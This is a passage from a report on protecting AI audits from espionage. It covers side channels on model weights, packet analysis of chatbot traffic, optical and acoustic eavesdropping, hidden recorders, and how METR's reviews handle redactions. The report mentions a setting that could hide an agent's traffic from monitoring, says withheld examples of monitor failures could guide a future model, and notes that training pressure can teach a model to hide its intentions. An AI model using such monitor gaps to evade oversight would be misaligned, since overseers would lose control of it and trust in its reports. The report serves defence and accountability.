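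None of these experiments recovered a frontier model from a data centre, where developers split large models across many GPUs that radiate at the same time. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals but left this for later work. The security researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin concludes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of large language models. He expects attackers to seek less detailed information, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each weight uses, and to use it alongside other ways of copying a model.

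Reading a screen near an outside wall is therefore a more realistic threat to most audits than recovering the model. Recovering the model becomes slightly more realistic if the developer moves a small model onto one server in the audit room, because that server is more like the machines in these experiments. A dishonest auditor also has an advantage over a stranger in the corridor, since the auditor can choose the model's inputs. Device searches should find an antenna or probe, and hundreds of repeats of the same input would appear in the query log.

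### What encrypted traffic reveals

Auditors who use a remote interface send questions and receive answers over the internet. Encryption hides the words but usually not the size and timing of the packets. Many chatbots send their answers piece by piece as the model produces them. If a provider sends each token (a word or part of a word) in its own packet, an eavesdropper can work out each token's length, then use a language model to find sentences that fit those lengths.

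*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used such patterns to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. It also reports that a system called AgentPrint used them to identify which AI agent had produced the traffic in a recording, with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications.

Grouping several tokens into each packet makes individual words harder to recover, but *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that the overall pattern of packets can still reveal the topic. The researchers tested 28 models and trained software to pick out conversations about one sensitive subject, such as money laundering, from a much larger number of unrelated ones. For many of the models, the software could be set to catch 5–20% of the sensitive conversations with no false identifications, which may be enough for an eavesdropper who can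 watch for weeks.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extended this to groups of AI agents working together. Packet sizes, directions, timing and bursts revealed the model in use, the category of the prompt and the agents' task. *Detecting Shadow AI* puts the accuracy of identifying the model at 97.7%.

An eavesdropper on an audit might benefit most from learning that a test is taking place. A sudden increase in traffic between an auditor and a developer, in a pattern that matches no public model, could suggest that a launch is near. METR's codenames would not hide this. The eavesdropper needs access to some point on the connection, such as a hotel's Wi-Fi or an internet provider, and has to train software for each model and provider, which gives only a probability as its answer.

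Padding hides packet sizes by filling packets up to a standard length. Providers can also group tokens, add dummy packets or insert random delays. These measures use more bandwidth or make the service slower. *Whisper Leak* found that padding, grouping and dummy packets each gave incomplete protection.

Auditors can often avoid the problem because they don't need to watch an answer appear word by word. The developer's server could collect the results and send them as one file at a fixed time each day, padded to a multiple of ten megabytes. The 48-megabyte file of activations from the earlier example would grow to 50 megabytes, an increase of about 4%. On a day with no results, the server would send ten megabytes of padding, so an eavesdropper who saw a file of that size could not tell whether the auditor had run anything. Daily delivery would suit automated tests but not an auditor who is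 trying to provoke a model in conversation.

### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap leaves an eavesdropper no network traffic to analyse, but the monitor still emits radiation and the keyboard still makes sound. An attacker can read these signals without breaking into the computer or leaving a record on it.

Malware can also create a signal on purpose. In 1998, Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson showed that a program could make a monitor transmit hidden data to a nearby radio by controlling the patterns on the screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention later demonstrations that sent data from air-gapped computers by ultrasound, through disk cables, and by making their memory produce Wi-Fi signals.

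Malware can send data out through the signals that equipment gives off, but only slowly. In 2022, Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University used a disk cable as an antenna to send about one bit per second over roughly a metre. At that speed, a 5,000-character training recipe would take 11 hours to send, and a trillion weights would take about 250,000 years. The malware first has to reach the computer, perhaps hidden in test software that an auditor brings, so scanning that software protects against these leaks as well as ordinary attacks.

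An attacker can also make a device leak by beaming electromagnetic signals at it. Researchers did this to headphones and landline phones and recovered the sound the devices were playing, according to *Even Concrete Walls Can't Stop This Headphone Eavesdropping Attack* (Leong, 2026). *Active electromagnetic data exfiltration from various home/office devices* (Laskov, 2026) reports that this worked from up to 30 metres away for headphones and three metres for landlines.

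That is a minor drawback of the landline recommended earlier as a substitute for an auditor's phone. The landline is still the better choice, because an attacker has to get much closer to it and it cannot photograph a screen. The developer should place it well away from outside walls, and auditors should not discuss secrets on it.

### Defences and their costs

The table compares the main physical defences. Its entries on filters and cable separation reflect general engineering practice rather than tests in AI audits.

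| Defence | What it does | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Weakens radio waves and sound before they reach an outsider | Larger antennas, devices hidden inside the room | An inner room and control of the space around it |
| Shielded room | Blocks radio waves in both directions | A receiver inside, an open door, unfiltered wires | Specialist construction, testing and maintenance |
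| Filtered power | Stops signals leaving along the supply wiring | Signals that travel through the air | A suitable filter on every power line that enters the room |
| Separate cabling | Keeps secret signals from spreading to ordinary wires | Direct radiation from equipment | Duplicate cables, extra space and regular inspections |
| Masking noise | Makes reconstruction harder | Attackers who can average many recordings | Interference, or slower computing |

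A shielded room is a metal enclosure, often called a Faraday cage. Any wire that passes through the wall can pick up a signal inside and radiate it outside, so the builder has to filter the power supply. Data can enter and leave by optical fibre, which carries light instead of an electric current. The room needs a special door, and it protects much less while the door is open.

Separate cabling limits leakage between wires that run side by side. A changing current in one wire produces a small current in its neighbour, so a cable carrying unencrypted secrets could pass some of its signal to a phone line that leaves the building. Government installers call the secret side "red" and the ordinary side "black", and keep them apart. This is simple when the room is first fitted out, but someone can easily undo it later by plugging a printer into the wrong socket or moving a desk, so the cables need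 to be inspected before each audit.

Masking the signals with noise has more awkward side effects. Xiao and colleagues found that a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer reduced ModelSpy's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Deliberate jamming would work better but could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, and jammers are generally illegal in the United States. The developer could instead run dummy models on the same GPU to obscure the real one, but this would slow the audit and use expensive computing time.

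Fernández and colleagues added barely noticeable noise to the picture on a screen, which made most of the text their network recovered illegible. This costs almost nothing, but an attacker who knew about it could probably retrain the network on noisy pictures, so it should not be the only defence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce shielding against radio emanations at ISL4, to protect against routine operations by leading state agencies. The shielding can enclose a room or only certain equipment, such as important servers or a training cluster. ISL4 also includes masking noise and sensors that detect unusual radio signals. At ISL5, the SCIF standard covers the whole facility.

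The traditional cybersecurity experts' doubts about whether shielding is worth the money are reasonable for most audits. An attacker who can trick an employee into revealing a password has little reason to capture signals through a wall with an antenna. Shielding becomes more worthwhile as the developer blocks easier attacks. Because it takes a long time to install, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who expect to need ISL4 to start planning early.

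A developer at ISL3 can still get much of the benefit cheaply. Several of these experiments used ordinary commercial receivers, which attackers below the state level could easily obtain. The developer could choose an audit room in the middle of the building, put monitors and servers on the side furthest from any space outsiders can enter, and keep video cables short. It could then rent or build a shielded room only for audits where someone will read the most valuable training secrets.

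## Watching and listening from outside the room

People can steal secrets from an audit by watching or listening, without touching a computer. A room shielded against radio waves does not hide a whiteboard that faces a window or protect a conversation that continues in the lift. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several methods: watching or listening from outside the building, using reflections and vibrations, hiding a recorder in the room, taking over equipment that is already there, and reading over someone's shoulder.

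Watching or listening from outside the room captures too little data to be much use for stealing weights. A thief might get a password by watching a screen, but would still have to copy the files. A training recipe, however, can be short enough to read aloud in a few minutes, so a thief may need only one screen or conversation to steal it.

### Through windows and across open ground

In 1980, US drug agents used a telescope to read labels on containers inside a flat across the street. The same method would work on a screen. A person with normal eyesight can read letters 3 millimetres high from about two metres, so a telescope that magnifies 50 times could make them readable from roughly 100 metres in good conditions. Whiteboard writing is often ten times as tall, so it can be read from much further away. An upper floor gives little protection, because a drone can hover outside it.

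Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a handheld directional microphone with a stated range of 150 metres. That figure probably applies to open air. Ordinary speech is about 60 decibels at one metre and loses about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 150 metres it is about 16 decibels, which is quieter than a whisper. A closed window would remove much of what is left. The microphone is therefore a greater threat to auditors who discuss their work on a terrace or while walking to lunch than to those in a closed room.

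An eavesdropper can use a laser to listen through a closed window. Speech makes the glass vibrate slightly, and the eavesdropper can measure the vibration from the light that bounces back. In *Eavesdropping by Visual Vibrations*, the security writer Bruce Schneier remembers military rules that required people to close their blinds because of lasers. Blinds hide the objects in the room but don't stop the glass from vibrating.

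### Reflections in spectacles and faces

Someone outside may still be able to read a screen that faces away from the window if something behind the auditor reflects it. *EyeQ* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered screen contents from reflections in teapots, spoons, plastic bottles and spectacles.

Video calls give an attacker a camera close to the auditor's face. Long, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Private Eye*, studied what someone on a call could read from reflections in another participant's glasses. In a controlled laboratory, with an ordinary 720p webcam, they recognised letters 10 millimetres high with more than 75% accuracy. Schneier (2022), in *Leaking Screen Information on Zoom Calls through Reflections in Eyeglasses*, quotes a report that this letter height corresponds to 28-point type, a size used for headings.

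The main limit is the number of pixels. Long and colleagues found that a 10-millimetre letter on a screen 30 centimetres from the glasses was only five pixels tall in the webcam picture. At that scale, ordinary 12-point text would be about two pixels tall, which is too small to read. A 4K camera has three times as many rows of pixels, so the same text would be about six pixels tall. Image noise makes text harder to read than its height in pixels implies. Long and colleagues expect 4K cameras to reveal most website headings but only some text documents.

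With prescription spectacles, the reflection of a letter in the middle of the screen disappeared once the wearer's head turned more than about eight degrees to either side. But an attacker can record the whole call and look for moments when the reflection is visible. Recognising a page is also easier than reading it. Long and colleagues identified which of 100 popular websites a person had open with up to 94% accuracy.

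People without spectacles also reflect light from their screens. In *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained software to identify which of 28 applications someone was using from the light on their face. It was right 99.32% of the time in tests with 24 people in 13 indoor settings. A virtual background doesn't help, because the face stays visible. However, the smallest patch of on-screen colour the researchers could detect from its reflection on a face filled a sixteenth of the screen, so this method cannot read text. An attacker would learn that the auditor had a code editor open, but not what the code was.

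In a video interview, the interviewee is best placed to try this. An employee of the developer could record the call and look for the auditor's notes reflected in the auditor's glasses. The auditor can avoid this by keeping notes on paper or turning off the camera before opening anything sensitive. Long and colleagues also built a prototype that blurs the glasses in the video.

### Sound from a bag of crisps

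Sound makes nearby objects move by about a thousandth of a millimetre. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) recovered sound from silent video of these movements. In the video, an object typically moved by between a hundredth and a thousandth of a pixel. No single pixel shows movement this small clearly, so their software averaged the movement over the whole object and turned it back into sound.

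In one well-known test of recovering sound from video, a high-speed camera filmed a bag of crisps through soundproof glass while a person spoke near it. The camera was 15 feet (4.6 metres) away, according to MIT News. The recovered speech was noisy but understandable. The glass did not help because the information travelled as light, which a closed blind would have blocked.

Most of the other experiments used sound of at least 80 decibels, as loud as an actor on stage, and a camera within two metres. Davis and colleagues found that an object's movement was roughly proportional to the sound pressure. Ordinary speech is about 20 decibels quieter than a stage voice, so its pressure is a tenth as high and it would move the bag a tenth as far.

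A camera normally needs thousands of frames per second to recover sound from a vibrating object, because it can capture only frequencies up to half its frame rate. Davis and colleagues partly avoided this limit with an ordinary 60-frame-per-second camera, which records each picture row by row, so every row shows the object at a slightly different moment. This gave them about 62,000 samples per second, with 30% missing, and let them recover part of a poem played through a loudspeaker.

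Later systems are faster or work from further away. The 2014 software took two to three hours to process a video. *Event2Audio* (2025) describes a system that works in real time, with an intelligibility score of 0.67 out of 1. The 2014 scores for recorded speech ranged from 0.59 to 0.77, but the comparison is rough because *Event2Audio* measured a loudspeaker's own membrane, an easier target than a bag. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System* (2025) cites Lamphone, a system that recovered speech from up to 35 metres away by measuring the tiny movements of a light bulb.

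Radar can also measure vibrations, even in the dark. *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) uses radar reflections from several objects in a room to work out who is speaking and what they say. Blinds may not stop radar, since it can pass through cloth and some other materials. A room with metal shielding would be much safer.

### Recorders hidden in the room

All these remote methods struggle with distance and noise. A recorder in the room avoids both, but someone has to put it there.

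In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden plaque of the Great Seal of the United States. The plaque contained a listening device that worked only when someone outside aimed a radio beam at it. American officials did not find it until 1952. A detector that picks up radio transmissions would have found nothing while the beam was off, so a search also has to include taking objects apart.

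Spies can also plant listening devices during building work. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers renovated government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil worth billions of dollars. A developer that builds an audit room should therefore check who installs the walls, lights and furniture.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder in an executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and the company fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge related to intercepting conversations.

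According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors told the court in November that the engineer's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from throughout September. They said many of these may contain trade secrets. They also described AI-generated transcripts and said he was often in contact with people linked to the Saudi government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings in total.

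Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no covert ties to its government and has cooperated with investigators. On 24 November, a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

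OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. Training secrets could still have leaked if people described them aloud in the room. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous speech would come to about 1.4 million words.

Whatever the court decides, the discovery shows weaknesses that an audit room could share. Locks do not stop a person who is allowed into the building. A USB port can power a recorder for as long as the television stays plugged in. The room had no security camera when someone installed the device, although The Korea Times reports that other cameras recorded Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month. A camera outside an audit room's door would be better than one inside, which could film the secrets and reveal the auditor's work to the developer.

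### Equipment that is already there

An attacker may not need to plant a device if the room already has microphones and cameras. In 2018, researchers disclosed flaws that could have let an attacker spy through Crestron touch panels, which were common in hotels and conference rooms. In March 2021, attackers accessed video and images from some customers of Verkada, a security-camera company. If a developer installs a camera to protect whiteboards, an attacker who gains access to it could read what is written on them.

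Equipment without a microphone can pick up speech. *HVAC-EAR* (2025) describes how an attacker could recover speech from the pressure sensors in a ventilation system. The attack worked well only when the speaker was within 1.2 metres of the sensor. *Who Speaks What from Afar* mentions earlier work that used the laser distance sensors on robot vacuum cleaners to recover speech.

The easiest solution is to remove this equipment from the audit room. Two auditors reading documents don't need a television, a conference phone or a smart control panel. If they need a large screen, they can use a monitor without a camera, microphone or network connection.

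### Reading over a shoulder

Shoulder surfing needs no equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments in which security testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The offices were ordinary, and "sensitive information" covers far more than technical secrets, so the figures show how careless people are with screens rather than how often training secrets leak.

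Auditors are especially exposed when they travel between clients, because a stranger on a train or plane can sit within a metre of the screen for hours. A privacy filter darkens the screen when it is viewed from the side, which helps against the person in the next seat but not against someone directly behind. Auditors should not read confidential material while travelling.

### Easier ways to get the same secret

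The experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as the most serious threat, and an attacker who can coax a secret out of a former employee has no reason to spy on the room from outside. Attackers can also steal secrets by breaking into an ordinary chat system. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its AI designs from a staff discussion forum, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

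Alfozan is also accused of using simpler methods. Prosecutors say he photographed a confidential document and, according to Antena 3, that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with Saudi organisations. An internal assistant that can search everyone's messages may reveal more than a microphone, and faster, so developers should limit what such tools can show before they pay for a soundproof room.

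Some physical methods are also more likely to be used than others. People have successfully used telescopes, hidden recorders and shoulder surfing outside the laboratory, while the evidence here for attacks using spectacle reflections, light bulbs and ventilation sensors comes from researchers' experiments. It would be reasonable to protect every audit against the proven methods and to treat any protection against the experimental ones as a bonus from measures such as blinds.

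### Preparing the room

Many of the useful measures are cheap. The table shows the level at which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce each measure. The cost ratings are rough judgements and do not come from RAND.

| Measure | Level | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the windows or use a room without any | ISL3 | Sound, and possibly radar | Low |
| Lock away papers and leave nothing on whiteboards | ISL3 | Anything in use at the time | Low |
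| Fit privacy filters to exposed screens | ISL4 | People directly behind the user | Low |
| Scan the network for unknown devices | ISL4 | Recorders that never connect to it | Moderate |
| Add masking noise to the windows | ISL4 | Recorders inside the room | Moderate |
| Build an acoustically isolated room | ISL4 | Recorders inside the room | High |
| Ban all remote work on the secrets | ISL5 | What people remember | High |

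A developer can buy privacy filters before ISL4. It could also place each desk so that the screen faces a solid wall, with nothing shiny behind the user. An inner room is the best choice here, as it is against electromagnetic eavesdropping.

Sound insulation and masking noise work together. Suppose people in the room speak at 60 decibels and the wall removes 35, leaving 25 decibels in the corridor. At night, when the corridor is nearly silent, someone with a good microphone might understand the conversation. If a loudspeaker in the corridor adds steady noise at 40 decibels, the voices are 15 decibels quieter than the noise, and a more sensitive microphone doesn't help because it amplifies both.

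Noise protects speech better than it protects a screen, because people usually say a sentence only once, so an attacker has no repeated copies to average. The noise should come from the walls, windows and doors rather than the middle of the room, where it would make people talk louder. It should also be random noise rather than music, because an attacker with a copy of the song can subtract it from the recording.

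Fully soundproof rooms make sense mainly for developers that expect attacks by states, or for the few conversations about a developer's most valuable training methods. For most audits, a well-fitting door, a masking loudspeaker and an empty room next door would provide much of the same protection.

### Searching for hidden devices

Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that a specialist team found the OpenAI recorder while searching the room for surveillance equipment. Such a search, often called a sweep, should cover sockets, ceiling panels, furniture and the backs of screens as well as radio signals, because a radio detector will not pick up a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it.

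A sweep can find only devices that are already in the room. If sweeps take place every 30 days and someone plants a recorder at a random time between them, it will run for an average of 15 days before the next sweep, which is most of a three-week audit. The developer should therefore sweep the room just before the audit starts, lock it whenever it is empty, and put numbered seals on ports and panels so that a quick daily check can show whether anyone has opened them. It should sweep again after any repairs.

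The developer also has reason to listen in on the auditors, who need to discuss which explanations they doubt and what they plan to test next. A recorder in their room would let the developer prepare its answers. If the developer's own security team sweeps the room for recorders, the auditors have to trust it not to leave one behind. A specialist firm that both sides accept would be better, or the auditors could bring their own specialist and let the developer supervise.

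### Talking and working elsewhere

Auditors are most likely to talk about what they have read when they leave the room for a break. RAND's rule that people may discuss protected secrets only in approved areas starts at ISL5, but a simpler rule against discussing technical details in corridors, lifts, taxis, restaurants or hotels would suit any audit. This rule is much easier to follow if the developer gives the auditors a second private room where they can eat and talk, because without one they will probably have those conversations in a café.

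Limits on remote work should depend on the material. An auditor could reasonably review test scores at home in a room with a closed door and covered windows, away from other people and smart speakers. Unpublished training methods should stay at the developer's premises. RAND's ISL4 limit allows remote work only from approved office locations, which would rule out homes and hotels. This could exclude auditors who live far away or care for someone at home, so the developer should apply the limit only to the parts of the audit that involve its most valuable secrets.

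## What auditors may publish and what is redacted

A public audit report can reveal secrets that shielded walls and phone lockers protected during the audit. Once it is published, rivals can study it indefinitely and the developer cannot recall it. But if the developer redacts too much, the public gets the auditor's conclusions without the evidence needed to check them.

### How a report can leak a secret

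A single number in an audit report may reveal how much a developer's methods have improved. Developers sometimes describe a model by its effective compute, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) defines as the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Suppose an audit report states that a new model has 12 times the effective compute of the previous one. A rival that knows roughly how many chips the developer uses might estimate that the actual computation grew only fourfold. The rival could then divide 12 by 4 and infer that the developer's methods became about three times as efficient. It would know there was an improvement worth looking for, though not how the developer achieved it.

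A comparison between two models can also reveal information. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because it resembled the earlier Opus 4.5. METR found the resemblance less reassuring because Anthropic had told it privately how the scale and training had changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* explains that METR reworded this point before publication to reveal less about those changes. A rival can still infer from the published wording that Opus 4.6 may have been more than a minor update.

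An auditor's reason for being confident can be just as revealing. In November 2026, METR wrote that it was confident Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This suggests to rivals that the acceleration came from better methods, but doesn't reveal which ones. To show how it ruled out compute, METR would probably have had to publish Anthropic's figures.

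### From draft to publication

Suppose an auditor finds a flaw like the one METR found at Anthropic, where changing one setting could hide an AI agent's traffic from monitoring. The finding could go through these steps:

1. The auditor writes a full draft, which names the setting and says that it affected 12% of traffic in May. The draft marks both details as non-public.
2. The developer reads the draft and asks the auditor to remove the whole paragraph, because an attacker could use it.
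3. The auditor agrees to withhold the name of the setting until the developer has fixed the flaw. The auditor refuses to remove the finding itself, because readers need it to judge the monitoring, and offers to replace "12%" with "more than a tenth".
4. The public version describes the flaw in general terms. A marked gap shows where the name was, with the reason for withholding it and a note on whether it affected the conclusion.
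5. The full draft goes to a restricted reader, such as a regulator, who can check that the gap contains what the auditor says it does.

The example is invented, but METR and Anthropic have used most of these steps. For instance, METR's November report calls unreleased models "Model 2", "Model 3" and "Model 4". METR understood these names to differ from Anthropic's internal codenames.

The developer's review can also correct mistakes. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a draft of its risk report on Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and returned its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR wrote a second review that dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, listing them in an appendix. METR published both reviews and recommended the earlier one because it covered the report as METR had originally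 received it.

### Four criteria for a redaction

Anthropic's risk reports assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gives METR an unredacted version and publishes a redacted one. It may also ask METR to cut material from its review, so either the published report or the review may omit secrets.

METR used four criteria to judge the redactions in Anthropic's reports in October 2025 and March 2026:

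- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reason Anthropic gives publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redaction weighs Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing information matters to any substantive disagreement METR has with the report.

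In October 2025, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. They were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell that nothing else had been removed.

METR asked for one change. Anthropic had withheld the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models, and METR thought readers needed at least a summary. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but not the estimate itself. METR considered this appropriate, although no other redactions were material to its assessment. Without the figure, readers had to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledged that it could not directly verify the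 estimate, which it had taken largely on trust from Anthropic.

Unredacted access still improved the public report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's original answers, but it could tell readers about the correction.

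The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted all five. However, it thought that the public-safety label should also mention operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The missing information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's powers over METR's own review were broader. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information, and during the pilot it could also veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. METR could tell people throughout that it was carrying out the review, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared.

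### Evidence missing without a gap

These criteria apply only to marked redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, covered a report that had none. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the rest out.

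METR (2026) judged that this report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size and the way Anthropic asked the questions. A page with no visible redactions can look more open than one with several, even if it leaves out more. An auditor should therefore list the main evidence behind each conclusion and say how much of it the public can see.

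The October 2026 review had a similar problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low, using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

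METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review had no redactions, but readers of the public report could not see the examples behind one of METR's most important criticisms.

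Withholding the examples of failed monitoring may have been justified, because they could show an attacker, or a future model, what the monitors miss. But Anthropic could probably have said that the examples showed weaknesses without giving details. METR conveyed much of this when it disclosed how the examples affected its judgement.

### November 2026: most of the key evidence withheld

On 5 November, METR published a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had given it internal test scores, records of training compute and efficiency, and about 15 staff interviews. Much of this is information a competitor would most like to have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that it submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic refused a small number of requests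 for information it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

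METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public version supports this estimate with scores on a combined benchmark, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It also contains a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

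METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important question. METR's own view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. Other experts might reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but they could not examine it.

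### A real secret or a convenient omission

Anthropic defends the redactions on safety as well as commercial grounds. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

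This argument is plausible. The report could have contained several training secrets, each short enough to state in a sentence, and rivals would have learned from METR's endorsement which ones worked. But the argument gets stronger as the findings become more alarming, because faster progress gives rivals more to copy. If Anthropic alone decides how much to redact on this basis, the public may see less evidence as its need for evidence grows.

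Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outside researchers need to see auditors' evidence to find mistakes and develop better methods. Financial auditors, by contrast, can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to check accounts.

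The August risk report shows how an omission can favour the developer without protecting much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

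Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out "roughly two" and the private version's caveat, because neither reveals a training method. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference could matter for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

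This does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish the criticism. But the case shows why auditors should review the redacted passages and also check whether the private evidence supports what the public text implies.

### What the new agreements allow

Publishing the terms of access helps readers judge how independent a report is. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then announced three tiers of access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms.

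| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator may challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
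| OpenAI pilot (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Under the third tier, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and any redactions it makes must be narrowly defined. The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions are not evidence that the new terms have failed. A later report produced under those terms would be a better test of them.

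Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by an employee who misunderstood a project. It could also let OpenAI keep out an accurate but embarrassing statement by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI declines and how that limits the conclusions, which makes a refusal harder to hide.

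A right to disclose redactions is most useful when the auditor lists the redactions by type instead of saying only that the report "contains redactions". After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato explained that the published report left out details of a questionnaire, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

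### Who may read the full version

Someone other than the developer or auditor could read the full report and tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no such reader. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, but only METR and the companies could check this.

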